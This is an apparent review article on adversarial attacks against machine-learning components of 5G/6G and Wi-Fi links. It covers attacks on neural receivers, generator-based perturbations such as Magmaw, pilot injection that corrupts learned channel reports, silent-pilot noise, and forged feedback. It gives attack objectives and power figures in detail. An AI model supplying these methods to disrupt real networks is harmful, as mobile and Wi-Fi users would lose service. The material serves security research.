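The obvious attack on this chain measures the errors in the decoded message and traces the gradient back through the ten decoding rounds and the neural network to the received signal. Saini and colleagues tried this with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It performed almost the same as a one-step attack, and neither did significantly better than noise of equal power. Up to a PSR of −8 dB, none of the three had a visible effect, and at 0 dB all three made nearly every block fail.

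Saini and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient masking, which means that harmful perturbations exist but the gradient does not lead to them. They trace it to the step in which the decoder combines the bits of one group. For two confidences $a$ and $b$, the combined confidence is

$$a \boxplus b = 2\tanh^{-1}\!\big(\tanh(a/2)\,\tanh(b/2)\big)$$

The function $\tanh$ levels off near 1 for large inputs. When $b$ is 2, lowering $a$ from 10 to 9 changes the result only from 1.9997 to 1.9991, because the result depends mostly on the smaller input. An attacker who has made real progress against the first bit therefore sees almost no change after this step. Confidences also grow from round to round, so more of them reach the flat part of the curve.

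The gradient shrank accordingly. In Saini and colleagues' measurements, its length for NeuralReceiver fell from about $10^{-3}$ after the first round to about $10^{-7}$ after the fifth. For DeepRx it reached $10^{-9}$ after the fourth. The attack algorithm compensates for small gradients by rescaling them all to the same length, but at these sizes rounding errors can determine much of a gradient's direction.

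The combining step may not be the only cause of the shrinking gradient, because the standard loss is also nearly flat once the decoder is confidently right. For a correct bit with a ratio of 16, its slope is about one ten-millionth. Confidence rises over the same rounds in which the gradient shrinks, so the measurements do not separate the two effects. Measuring the damage earlier in the chain avoids both.

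Saini and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One adds up the errors after every decoding round, so that the early rounds still supply a useful gradient. The other ignores the decoder and attacks the bit confidences directly, by maximising

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\{0,\; m - s_j\ell_j\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of coded bits, $\ell_j$ is the confidence for bit $j$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if the correct bit is a 1 and $-1$ if it is a 0. The product $s_j\ell_j$ is positive when the receiver is right about the bit. With the margin $m$ set to 2, a bit with a product of 5 adds nothing to the sum, a barely correct bit with a product of 0.5 adds 1.5, and a wrong bit with a product of −3 adds 5. The attacker therefore concentrates its power on bits that are already doubtful or wrong, until the decoder has more errors than it can correct.

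Both methods made nearly every block fail on both receivers, at every PSR from −12 to 0 dB, as long as the attacker applied each perturbation to the channel it was computed for.

A failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. Anyone who tried only the standard attack would have wrongly reported that these receivers withstand crafted signals as well as they withstand noise. Athalye and two other researchers described the same problem in 2018 for defences of image models. One symptom, also seen here, is that an attack with many steps does no better than an attack with one. The best check is to try a second attack that computes its gradient in a different way.

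### Unseen channels and the pull of the pilots

An outsider would have to choose the perturbation before knowing the user's channel. Saini and colleagues imitated this by applying their perturbations, unchanged, to new simulated channels. The attack on the bit confidences then caused these losses:

| PSR | Blocks lost, NeuralReceiver | Blocks lost, DeepRx |
|---|---|---|
| −12 dB | 23% | 3% |
| −8 dB | 63% | 29% |
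| −4 dB | 76% | 72% |

On NeuralReceiver, half the blocks failed at a PSR of about −10 dB. The attack on the decoding rounds needed −5 dB to do the same damage, and noise needed −1.5 dB. In the earlier link budget, an ordinary phone achieves roughly −10 dB from twice the user's distance. The 8.5 dB advantage over noise would let the attacker stand about 1.75 times as far away as a noise jammer of equal power.

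The crafted signal's advantage over noise is smaller for heavier damage. The crafted signal destroyed 76 percent of blocks at −4 dB, and noise needs between −1.5 and 0 dB to do the same, a difference of 2.5 to 4 dB. Crafting is therefore more useful for making a connection slow and unreliable than for cutting it off.

The attack on bit confidences carries over to new channels better than the attack on the decoding rounds. At −12 dB, the attack on the decoding rounds made only 0.014 percent of blocks fail on new channels, because its perturbations fitted the old channels too closely. The attack on bit confidences had concentrated its power on the OFDM symbols that carry pilots, although the attacker had no information about where these were. Pilots occupy the same positions in every transmission, whatever the channel. A given amount of power also does the most harm there, because an error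 on a pilot distorts the channel estimate that the receiver applies to many surrounding data symbols, whereas an error on one QPSK data symbol directly affects two bits.

This concentration makes the comparison with noise less clear, because the noise was spread evenly over the whole grid. The size of the code suggests that two of the 14 OFDM symbols carried pilots. A signal confined to those two would have seven times its average power there, or 8.5 dB more, which equals the attack's entire advantage over noise at the 50 percent mark. Plain noise sent only during the pilots might therefore do similar damage, but Saini and colleagues compared their attack only with noise on the full grid. The attack's preference for pilots agrees with the results of PyJama, a 2024 simulation they cite, in which a jammer learned how to divide its power among OFDM symbols against conventional receivers. Pilot-based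 reception in general may therefore explain part of the weakness. Saini and colleagues did not attack a conventional receiver, so their results do not show that a neural one is more fragile.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work over the air, because the simulation places the perturbation directly at the antennas with perfect timing. An unknown phase difference between the perturbation and the user's signal should matter less than it did in earlier attacks. Each new user channel has its own random phase, so a perturbation that works on unseen channels already tolerates such a difference. But a real attacker's channel would also weaken the perturbation on some subcarriers and distort it differently at each antenna. The unseen channels also came from the same statistical model as the earlier ones, at the same noise level, so they were an easier test than channels from a different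 street would be.

### Transmitters and receivers trained as one network

In a wireless autoencoder, the designer trains the transmitter (the encoder) and the receiver (the decoder) together. The message is often a number with, for example, 16 possible values. The system has no LDPC decoder to mask the gradient, so an attacker with a copy of the networks can backpropagate errors to the received signal.

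Sadeghi and Larsson attacked an autoencoder in 2019 with a single universal perturbation, as they had done with modulation classifiers. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that because this perturbation is always the same, a receiver that knows the pilots can measure it and subtract it from the signals that follow.

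Their solution was a generator of the kind that Magmaw later used. This network $G$ turns a random input $z$ into a perturbation $G(z)$, and the attacker draws a new $z$ for each transmission. Instead of searching for one perturbation, the attacker searches for the generator's weights:

$$\max_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_{y} L\big(f(y+G(z)),\,f(y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the target model and $y$ ranges over example signals. In each training step, the attacker samples $z$, generates a perturbation, rotates it by a random phase, adds it to a batch of signals, and adjusts the generator to move the model's outputs further from its outputs on the original signals. The attacker does all the slow computation before the attack.

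Bahramali and colleagues added two goals for the generator. Its perturbations should differ widely, so that knowing one does not help to remove the next, and they should resemble ordinary noise. To enforce the resemblance, they used a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the perturbations from noise. This constraint lowered the discriminator's F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy) from 0.99 to 0.6, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and weakened the attack only slightly.

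In simulation, at a PSR of −6 dB, the generator raised an autoencoder's block error rate by four orders of magnitude even after adversarial training, while the single universal perturbation had hardly any effect. The generator also multiplied bit errors by nine in an early neural OFDM receiver, which read one block of pilots and one of data on 64 subcarriers. It cut a modulation classifier's accuracy from 69 to 23 percent even when the defender tried to subtract the perturbation, whereas the single perturbation cut it only to 67 percent. These results are strong evidence that varying the perturbation makes the attack more effective. They are weaker evidence of a real threat, because the simulated attacker's signal undergoes only a random phase shift on its way to the receiver, without the fading and echoes of a full radio channel.

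### Magmaw's test with real radios

Magmaw, which Chang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested the generator over the air. Its main targets compress and encode a picture or sentence in one step, a technique called joint source-channel coding. Researchers also call this semantic communication because it aims to preserve the content instead of every bit. 3GPP's first 6G technical report includes two use cases for semantic communication.

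Chang and colleagues built the link from two software-defined radios with one antenna each, operating at 2.4 GHz on 64 subcarriers in a 10 by 8 m space. They tested it both with a clear path between the radios and with a blocked one. A third radio sent the perturbations. They moved the third radio's antenna at random and recorded 2,000 measurements to sample the attacker's possible channels to the receiver.

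The generator had to work under much more uncertainty than the one from 2021. The attacker did not know the modulation, the order of the subcarriers, the length of a transmission or whether it carried an image, video, speech or text. During training, Chang and colleagues therefore repeated each perturbation until it covered the longest possible transmission, shuffled its values across the subcarriers and scaled it to the power limit. They then measured the damage on substitute models for all four media and adjusted the generator to increase the total damage.

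Magmaw lowered picture quality by up to about 8 dB, and comparisons with simpler attacks show why. On images, it reduced quality by up to 5.68 dB more than an ordinary universal perturbation did, and by up to 4.85 dB more than one that allowed only for errors in timing and phase. A perturbation trained on a system that sends single numbers, as in Bahramali and colleagues' work, did about as much harm as random noise. Magmaw harmed video more than still images because the decoder builds each frame on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. For speech, it caused up to 3.91 times the squared error that the baseline attacks did.

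When another model classified the received material, the attack succeeded 81.6 percent of the time on average, only 8.7 percent below the rate for an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong label was harder, with a success rate of up to 82 percent.

Encryption did not help much. Chang and colleagues added a scheme that encrypts the picture's symbols while preserving arithmetic on them, so disturbing the encrypted symbols also disturbs the picture. Picture quality still fell by up to 5.88 dB.

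In another test, the defender had a generator of the same design but with different weights. Subtracting its perturbations from the received signal made reception worse, because this in effect added a second disturbance. Even a defender who knew the exact perturbation, but not its timing and frequency offset, could undo at most 21 percent of the damage. A detector trained to recognise the attack ranked an attacked signal above a clean one in 54 to 57 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50.

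Chang and colleagues then compared Magmaw with RAFA on FIRE and DLoc, the two models from RAFA's original tests. They rebuilt both models from the published descriptions, code and data, and hardened them with RAFA's adversarial training. At a PSR of −12 dB, Magmaw lowered the accuracy of FIRE's predictions by 3.8 dB more than RAFA did. They did not repeat RAFA's test with a four-antenna router.

Two features of the set-up favour the attacker. First, the substitute models were variants of the target's design. For example, where the target's image encoder had eight layers, the substitutes had six and ten. An outsider attacking a manufacturer's unpublished network could not count on such a close match. Second, the receiver had a single antenna, so it could not separate the attacker's signal from the user's by direction, as a base station with many antennas might.

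### Several attackers and moving targets

Simulations from 2025 and 2026 use generators to attack links whose channels change quickly. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers sensors on trains and beside the track that report to a base station through an autoencoder. Its generator caused more block errors than the benchmark attacks did on a noisy channel, a fast-fading channel and a model of a high-speed railway. One term of the generator's training loss is computed from the decoder's output, so the attacker needs either the real decoder or a good substitute, although the paper describes the attack as needing no information about the target. The simulation also adds the perturbation after the channel, so the perturbation does not undergo the fast fading that the user's signal does.

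*Intelligent Disruption* (2026) gives each of four attackers 16 antennas and one target receiver. The receivers have a single antenna each and share a transmitter, so the attack is on devices, not the base station. Each attacker's beam leaks some power to the other three receivers, and the combined interference could reveal the attack. One network therefore sets the attackers' power based on the receivers' positions. A second network, a generator, shapes the perturbation based on the current attack channel.

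Among six methods, this combination had the highest success rate, the steadiest results as channels changed, and the smallest difference between attacked and clean signals. All six were crafted attacks, so the comparison does not show how much better any of them is than noise. The published training objective is also odd because it rewards the generator only for signals that the discriminator classifies as clean and does not explicitly reward decoding errors.

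Attackers would want a generator because it is much faster. Computing a perturbation took nearly an hour with an iterative universal method and about 24 seconds with a faster one, but 0.57 seconds with the generator. Setting the power took another 0.44 seconds. Even this is slow for a generator that depends on the current channel, because the channel of someone walking typically stays the same for only about 50 milliseconds. A central controller also needs every receiver's position and every attack channel to train the power control. Magmaw avoids the time limit by not using the current channel, which presumably makes its attack weaker.

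### When the learned link was harder to attack

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, found in simulation that a learned link was less fragile than a conventional one, although most of this work assumes the opposite. They sent images of 32 by 32 pixels over two links with the same bandwidth and transmit power. The learned link used joint source-channel coding, and the conventional link used ordinary image compression with an LDPC code. At an SNR of 12 dB, an attacker needed 14 times as much power to ruin the picture on the learned link as on the conventional one. In a second test, with channel reports instead of pictures and an SNR of 10 dB, the factor was 16.

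Zhang and colleagues explain this by the smoothness of the learned decoder. Let $G$ now be the largest factor by which the decoder can magnify a change in its input. They prove that the attack power needed to cause a squared error $D^*$ is at least

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{D^*}}{G} - \sqrt{N\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of received values and $\sigma^2$ is the noise power in each, provided that the first term is the larger one and the perturbation is small. A smoother decoder has a smaller $G$ and forces the attacker to use more power. Designers train these decoders on noisy signals, and a decoder that magnified small changes would do badly in training, so Zhang and colleagues argue that training on noise protects against attacks as a side effect.

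*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026), a survey, takes the contrary view that robustness to random noise does not imply robustness to crafted signals. Both views are mathematically possible, because training on noise limits a decoder's average sensitivity across all directions, while an attacker looks for the most sensitive one. The image link had 768 received values, so random noise puts on average only 1/768 of its power into any single direction. A decoder could therefore be highly sensitive in one direction and still perform well in noise. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that their decoder had no such direction, or at least none that their attacks could find. As with gradient masking, the measured robustness depends on the strength of the attack, and a better attack on the learned link would reduce the factor of 14. Their own method already needed much less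 power than an established one from image research.

The result also depends on what counts as damage. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of 18 percent of the full brightness range. A conventional link delivers a nearly perfect picture until its decoder fails and then loses everything, so an attacker who breaks the decoder meets any threshold. A learned link gets worse gradually. Good reconstructions usually score above 30 dB, so the 8 dB loss in Magmaw would be noticeable to a viewer but would not count as a success. If the threshold required less damage, the learned link could well appear more fragile than the conventional one.

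The conventional link also had disadvantages. In the 12 dB comparison, its code had only one redundant bit for every five message bits, far less redundancy than the code in Saini and colleagues' simulation. Its attacker could see the received signal, which an outsider cannot, and chose the symbols that were already closest to an error, giving extra weight to bits in weak parts of the code's structure. A working network would also resend a block that failed to decode, whereas gradual damage to a learned link may not trigger a retransmission.

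Finally, Zhang and colleagues' attacker disturbs only the symbols that carry content and leaves the receiver's knowledge of the channel intact. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026), a defence for image links, makes a similar assumption. But the attack on neural receivers concentrated its power on the pilots, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *SecDiff* that existing systems for joint source-channel coding remain vulnerable to false pilots. A smooth decoder offers less protection when its input depends on a wrong channel estimate.

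## Can an attacker corrupt the channel reports that users send to the base station?

An FDD base station cannot directly measure the downlink channel, so it aims its beams using the phones' reports. An attacker can interfere with a phone's measurement of the station's pilots, disturb the report in transit, or send false reports from a phone they control. In simulation, signals crafted to arrive during the pilots badly corrupted a neural encoder's reports, provided the attacker had a direct path to the phone. Disturbing the report in transit seems to achieve little when error checks protect its bits. False reports from a phone the attacker controls can do serious damage, though researchers have tested them mostly against conventional stations.

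### How 32,768 numbers become 208 bits

Of the codebooks that 5G phones use for their channel reports, the 3GPP standard requires only type I, according to *Localization Attack by Precoder Feedback Overhearing in 5G Networks and Countermeasures*. Outsiders can read these reports, and in the paper's simulations an eavesdropper could work out a phone's location from them.

A neural encoder would replace the codebook with a learned description of the channel. Zhai and colleagues simulated a station with 32 antennas and 1,024 subcarriers, so the channel to one phone consists of 32,768 complex numbers. Most of them are redundant because the wave reaches the phone along a limited number of paths. A Fourier transform rewrites the channel as echoes with different delays and directions. All the simulated echoes arrive within 27 time steps, which leaves 27 × 32 = 864 complex numbers, or 1,728 real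 ones.

The encoder, a transformer network, condenses these into 104 numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The phone rounds each one to −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 or 0.375 and sends a two-bit label for that level, so the report takes 208 bits. A second transformer, in the base station, turns the levels back into a channel.

Zhai and colleagues measure accuracy by the normalised mean squared error, which is the power of the error divided by the power of the true channel. Without an attack, the error was 0.5 percent (−22.75 dB) in the phone's own estimate and 8 percent (−10.83 dB) in the station's reconstruction. Compression caused nearly all of the station's error, and the reconstruction was already less accurate than the 15 to 20 dB that FIRE's designers considered necessary for multi-antenna transmission.

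### Intact bits that describe the wrong channel

Suppose one of the encoder's 104 outputs should be 0.2. The phone rounds it to 0.125 and sends the bits 10. If an attacker transmits during the pilots, the phone measures a different channel, and the output becomes, say, −0.3. The phone rounds this to −0.375 and sends 00. It computes the checksum from the bits it sends, so the report passes the checksum at the station. Retransmission cannot help, because no bits were lost.

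The simulated phone estimates the channel with a linear filter, which multiplies the received pilots by a fixed matrix $\mathbf{K}$. If the attacker sends $\mathbf{z}$ and its signal arrives through the channel $\mathbf{G}$, the estimate changes by

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{attacked}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{K}\,\mathbf{G}\mathbf{z}$$

The user's channel does not appear on the right-hand side, so an attacker who knows $\mathbf{K}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ can calculate this change without seeing the legitimate signal. The effect on the station's reconstruction still depends on the user's channel because the encoder and decoder are nonlinear, so the attacker has to look for a signal that causes a large error on average.

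Zhai and colleagues trained the same kind of generator for this purpose that Bahramali and colleagues had used. Its signal covers every attacking antenna and subcarrier and includes a fixed learned pattern. In each training step, they drew new user channels, attacker channels and noise, ran the signal through the estimator, encoder, rounding and decoder, and adjusted the generator to increase the final error. They kept the rounding in the simulation but ignored it when computing the gradient, because gradients cannot pass through rounding.

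The table gives their results for an attacker with a strong direct path to the phone and a PSR of −4 dB at the transmitters. Errors are percentages of the channel's power. The beam column gives the received power as a share of what a perfectly aimed beam would deliver.

| Attacker's signal | Error in the phone's estimate | Error at the station | Beam power | Rate (bit/s/Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
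| None | 0.5% | 8% | 92% | 3.290 |
| Copied pilots | 0.7% | 8% | 92% | 3.289 |
| Random noise, not aimed | 2% | 9% | 91% | 3.277 |
| Random noise, aimed at the phone | 53% | 36% | 73% | 2.988 |
| Fixed signal designed to spoil the phone's estimate | 366% | 66% | 57% | 2.662 |
| Fixed signal designed to spoil the station's reconstruction | 195% | 115% | 48% | 2.421 |
| Generator's signal | 191% | 121% | 49% | 2.429 |

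The generator raised the station's error from −10.83 to 0.84 dB, while unaimed noise raised it only to −10.31 dB. An error of 0.84 dB is 121 percent, which is worse than the 100 percent a decoder would get by always returning zeros. Even so, the phone kept about three quarters of its data rate, because roughly half the ideal beam power still reached it and halving the power lowers the rate by less than one bit per second per hertz.

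The simulation calculates the rate for only one phone. A station that serves several phones at once also uses their reports to keep each phone's beam away from the other phones, so a corrupted report could cause interference that the simulation does not count.

Copying the pilots, the older attack on conventional stations, had almost no effect. The copies were not aimed, and the phone's filter probably reduced their effect too, because it is tuned to channels like those it was built from and the attacker's path did not resemble them.

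### How much of the damage comes from the neural networks?

Knowing the encoder and decoder helped the attacker design a more damaging fixed signal, but most of the loss in data rate did not depend on that knowledge. The attacker needed only the conventional filter and the statistics of its own channel to design the fixed signal aimed at the phone's estimate. This signal caused the largest error in the phone's estimate, but the encoder and decoder removed much of that error, probably because they reproduce patterns typical of real channels and lose the rest. The signal still reduced the data rate by 19 percent, compared with 26 percent for the fixed signal designed with knowledge of the neural networks.

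The four strongest signals in the table each produced a smaller error at the station than in the phone, so by this measure the neural networks dampened the attack. Zhai and colleagues did not test a phone that reports through an ordinary codebook. Such a phone would use the same contaminated estimate to choose its entry, so its report could be at least as wrong. Their simulation demonstrates a way to attack learned feedback, but it does not show that learned feedback is more fragile than the codebook method it would replace.

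The generator harmed the reconstruction slightly more than the best fixed signal did, and the data rate slightly less. Its main advantage may be that its signal varies and is therefore harder to subtract.

### A weak transmission that arrives strong

The attacker transmits 40 percent as much energy as the station does during the pilots, but its signal is stronger at the phone because it can aim the signal using all 32 of its antennas together. The station cannot aim its pilots because it has to measure each antenna separately, which means sending each pilot from a single antenna.

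In the simulated channel with a strong direct path, that path carries 10/11 of the average power, so aiming along it multiplies the received power by about 29 (32 × 10/11), or 14.6 dB. Zhai and colleagues gave both links the same average gain, so unaimed noise arrives 4 dB below the pilots and aimed noise arrives more than 10 dB above them. They report that the received energy of the generator's signal and the aimed noise differed by only about 0.1 dB.

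Aimed noise is therefore the fairer baseline. Aiming the noise raised the station's error from 9 to 36 percent, and shaping the signal as well raised it to 121 percent. Shaping accounts for about half of the 11 dB gap between the generator and unaimed noise. A phone might also detect interference more than ten times as strong as the pilots, but Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

The attacker's equipment would also be conspicuous. The simulation uses a carrier frequency of 2 GHz and antennas half a wavelength apart, so a row of 32 is 2.3 m long. Its beam is about 3 degrees wide, or some 5.5 m at a distance of 100 m, so an attacker would have to know where the phone is and track it as it moves.

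### Why the attack needs a direct path

With a direct path to the phone, the attacker can roughly predict how the signals from its 32 antennas will add up, so it can set their phases to arrive in step. The combined amplitude is then 32 times that of one antenna, and the power is 32² = 1,024 times as high. Without a direct path, the phone receives only reflections, with an unpredictable phase from each antenna. The signals then partly cancel, and the total power is on average only 32 times that of one antenna. The reflections also distort the attacker's shaped signal differently each time, which makes the rest of the attack less effective.

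An attacker who knows the exact channel can compensate for the reflections. Zhai and colleagues tested this by training a separate generator for each of ten attacker channels and comparing it with a generator that knew only the channels' statistics. At a PSR of −4 dB, the station's reconstruction errors were:

| Attacker's path to the phone | Only statistics known | Exact channel known |
|---|---|---|
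| Strong direct path (ten times the reflected power) | 0.82 dB | 1.27 dB |
| Weaker direct path (2.5 times) | −0.25 dB | 1.35 dB |
| Reflections only | −8.59 dB | 1.27 dB |

When the signal arrived only by reflections, the attacker's knowledge of the exact channel raised the error from 14 to 134 percent and cut the data rate from 3.223 to 2.320 bit/s/Hz. When there was a strong direct path, this knowledge made little difference. Extra power did not help an attacker make up for not knowing a reflected channel. Even when the attacker transmitted as much energy as the station, the error averaged only 22 percent over three training runs.

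An attacker in an FDD network would struggle to learn the exact channel because the phone transmits only on the uplink frequency. If the phone was moving, training a new generator would also take too long. An attacker with an unobstructed view of the phone is more plausible.

Such an attacker does not need exact statistics. In a test at a PSR of −2 dB, the direct path was ten times as strong as the reflections. A generator trained for that ratio produced an error of 192 percent, and one trained for a ratio of 1.6 still produced 160 percent. But the test changed only the strength of the direct path and kept its direction as the attacker expected.

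The results also varied between training runs. With a strong direct path and a PSR of 0 dB, the average error over three runs was 291 percent, with a standard deviation of 188 percentage points. An attacker who can train several generators could keep the best one.

The simulation also favours the attacker by assuming perfect synchronisation and full knowledge of the neural networks, the pilots and the phone's filter. Zhai and colleagues did not test the attack over the air or with substitute networks, which a real attacker would probably need. Retraining the encoder and decoder on contaminated pilots reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

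### When a neural network estimates the channel

Unlike a linear filter, which responds to a perturbation in the same way on every channel, a neural estimator may respond strongly on some channels and hardly at all on others. An attacker may therefore find channels on which a small signal causes an unusually large error, but cannot tell whether the user's current channel is one of them.

In 2022, Hou, Wang and colleagues attacked such a learned estimator in *Undermining Deep Learning Based Channel Estimation via Adversarial Wireless Signal Fabrication*. According to Zhai and colleagues, the attack used interference that did not depend on the current input, and it compensated for the attacker's own channel using an estimate of that channel. RAFA combined the same two ideas the following year and tested them over the air on a model that predicts channels.

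In this case the target is the learned estimator, which could run in a phone or in a base station. In a base station, the attacker would transmit during the users' uplink pilots and would not have to wait for a report. In a phone with learned compression, the perturbation would pass through the neural networks for the estimator, the encoder and then the decoder, whereas the attack by Zhai and colleagues passed through only the encoder and decoder.

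### Disturbing the report on its way back

Early research placed the attack between the encoder and decoder. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, simulated a phone that transmits the encoder's outputs as analogue values instead of bits, so a signal added over the air changes the numbers that the decoder reads. The attacker knew the decoder and computed a single perturbation to add to every report. This had a destructive effect on the reconstructed channel.

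When a report is sent as bits, the receiver decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, and error correction repairs a limited number of wrong decisions, so a small perturbation usually leaves the report unchanged. A larger one causes errors that the checksum detects, and the station can discard the report. The attacker therefore has little chance of making the fine adjustments to the decoder's input that an adversarial example requires.

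This may be why later results differ so much. Zhai and colleagues report that, in an August 2026 paper, Zhu, Cui and colleagues found attacks on the link between encoder and decoder ineffective under the conditions they considered. Five of the six researchers behind that paper also worked on the pilot-injection study, in which the attack takes place earlier, before the phone forms its bits.

An attacker could instead replace the whole report. Computing the checksum requires no secret key, so a forged report can carry a correct checksum. *Beamforming Made Malicious* (2024) demonstrates forged reports on commodity Wi-Fi equipment, which sends its reports unencrypted. The paper describes its attack, BeamCraft, as the first to manipulate the traffic of such systems this way. The attack targeted Wi-Fi's standard beamforming, not a learned model.

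On a 5G uplink, the forger would have to overpower the phone's own report in its assigned slot. Erni and colleagues did this with connection messages, but not with channel reports. If the station used a neural decoder, a successful forger could choose all 208 bits instead of having to craft a perturbation that survives the radio channel.

### Noise where the station is silent

Besides reporting the channel, phones measure interference and recommend how many data streams the station should send at once, a number called the rank. To let phones measure interference, the station leaves some subcarriers, called silent pilots, empty at regular intervals. Anything a phone receives on them must come from noise or other transmitters.

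Dino (2025), in *From Passive Sniffing to Active Signal Injection*, filled the silent pilots with random noise. This made the phone greatly overestimate the interference on the subcarriers carrying data. Because streams share the station's power, a phone that measures strong interference recommends fewer of them. Dino and colleagues also presented the attack at the INFOCOM conference in May 2026.

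The test used a Google Pixel 6a and a Samsung Galaxy S25 on a private 5G network, with all the equipment close together. The attacker first had to find the silent pilots, which show up as gaps in the station's transmissions only when data fill the surrounding subcarriers. This took 35 milliseconds on average when the cell was fully loaded and 276 milliseconds at a load of 20 percent.

Under the attack, the number of streams the phone recommended fell from four to one within a couple of seconds, and its download speed fell from about 240 to 70 megabits per second. The transmission error rate stayed very low. The reported channel quality dropped at first, then recovered while the phone stayed on one stream. An operator looking at these figures would see a slow but reliable connection.

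Dino needed no model of the receiver and no control over the signal's phase, because any noise on the silent pilots raises the measurement. It also tolerated small timing errors. But the noise had to be strong to force the phone down to one stream, raising the interference and noise measured beside the phone by 28 dB, a factor of about 630. The noise's average power was much lower, because the silent pilots appeared only once every 20 milliseconds, in roughly one OFDM symbol out of 280.

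The attack targeted ordinary 5G reporting and involved no neural network. A learned link-adaptation model would receive the same false measurements if it used these reports. Dino did not test such a model, so it is unknown whether one would follow the false report or detect that the low error rate contradicts it.

An attacker can also change the recommended rank directly. According to Zhai and colleagues, Timilsina and Krunz (2025) did this in *Tampering Attacks on CSI Feedback Reports in 5G New Radio*. The rank is a field in the standard 5G report, so this attack does not exploit a learned encoder or decoder either.

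### False reports from a connected device

A dishonest user can harm other users by sending a false channel report, without disturbing anyone's signal. When a station serves several users at the same time and frequency, it computes all their beams together, so one user's report affects the others' beams. *Poisoned Feedback* (2010) exploited this dependence in calculations for a conventional multicast system. Meneghello, Restuccia and Rossi applied the same idea to the compressed reports that Wi-Fi devices send in *WHACK* (2024).

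In their set-up, the access point collects the users' reported channel directions as the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ and computes the antenna weights as

$$\mathbf{W} = \mathbf{V}(\mathbf{V}^{\dagger}\mathbf{V})^{-1}$$

where $\dagger$ means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. This method, called zero-forcing, gives each user its own signal and cancels the other users' signals, as long as the reports are accurate. The attacker overhears the victim's report, which is not encrypted, and designs its own report so that $\mathbf{V}^{\dagger}\mathbf{V}$ almost has no inverse. The weights then become very large and magnify small errors.

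For example, an access point with two antennas might serve a victim who reports $(1, 0)$ and an attacker who honestly reports $(0, 1)$. The access point sends each user's signal from a different antenna at strength 1. If the victim's true channel is $(1, 0.05)$, the attacker's signal leaks into the victim's receiver at 5 percent of the strength of the victim's own signal. If the attacker instead reports $(0, 0.1)$, the access point sends the attacker's signal ten times as strongly to compensate for the apparently weak channel, and the leak grows to 50 percent.

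Meneghello and colleagues also limited the access point's total power in their calculation, so the attacker can't raise the weights indefinitely. The attacker ranks the subcarriers by their effect on the victim, then changes its report only on the most useful ones. This search takes about 1.4 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor. The access point requests new reports roughly every 10 milliseconds, and a pedestrian moves only about 1.4 cm in that time. A false report based on the victim's last one should therefore still work in the next round.

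The experiment used real channels measured with commercial Wi-Fi routers at 20 positions in a room, and emulated the reports and transmissions in software. By changing its report on 150 of 256 subcarriers, the attacker raised the victim's bit error rate from almost zero to 0.5, the same as guessing every bit. The attacker's own reception remained good on average, so a dishonest user could disrupt someone else's connection without giving up its own.

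Compression made the attack harder than earlier research had suggested. A compressed Wi-Fi report gives less information than the full channel to both the attacker who overhears it and the access point that uses it. The attacker had to change 130 subcarriers to reach a bit error rate of 0.2, compared with fewer than 110 in a calculation with uncompressed channels.

WHACK's victim uses standard beamforming and no learned model. Meneghello and colleagues suggest learned reporting as a possible defence, because an attacker would find it harder to predict how the access point will respond to a false report. They also acknowledge that learned reporting has weaknesses. An attacker with a copy of the decoder could search for bits that produce a harmful channel, and the decoder would turn almost any 208 bits into a plausible-looking channel. Hiding the decoder would make this search harder, but under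 3GPP's plans, rival vendors would train matching encoders and decoders and might have to share models or training data to do so.

In *FGGM* (2025), malicious users send false channel state information (CSI) to a neural network that decides which users to serve together. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, so it learned from the results of its own decisions. In simulation, the false CSI reduced a victim's throughput by up to 70 percent.

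*FGGM* assumes that the attackers know the trained network, and justifies this as the worst case that operators should prepare for. Most earlier attacks on such scheduling also relied on knowing the victim's exact channel state information (CSI), which the attacker got by overhearing the victim's report. This is impractical when the base station measures the channel from the victim's uplink pilots, because the victim then sends no report.

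## Can a user mislead the models that set power, beams, handovers and spectrum access?

In simulation, a user can mislead these models, often by making small changes to the models' inputs. Several of the same kinds of false information and interfering signals would also mislead a station that follows fixed rules. For handovers, the strongest results involve attackers with more access than a user has, such as a cell that sends false information or a malicious control application.

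Unlike a neural receiver, these models mostly take as input a few numbers with a plain meaning, such as a position, a signal strength or a request for capacity. A dishonest user can therefore often mislead them by sending a false number, without needing a special waveform.

### Transmit power

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) reports an early test on a simulated network of four base stations, each with 100 antennas and five users. The attacked model is a neural network that takes the position coordinates of all 20 users, 40 numbers in total, and sets the power for each user in a cell. It imitates the results of a slower calculation that maximises the product of all the users' signal-to-interference ratios while keeping each station's total power within 500 milliwatts.

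The attacker shifts the reported positions to push that total over the limit:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\eta}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{5}\hat{\rho}_k(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\eta})\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\eta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the 40 coordinates, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ the changes to them, and $\hat{\rho}_k$ is the power the network assigns to user $k$. A limit of 20 cm per coordinate lets the attacker move each user diagonally by up to 28 cm. Manoj and colleagues used 40 steps of projected gradient descent and counted how often the total power exceeded the power limit. They tested a small network with about 7,000 weights and a large one with about 202,000. Each had one version for beams that only maximise signal strength at their own user and another for beams that also suppress interference.

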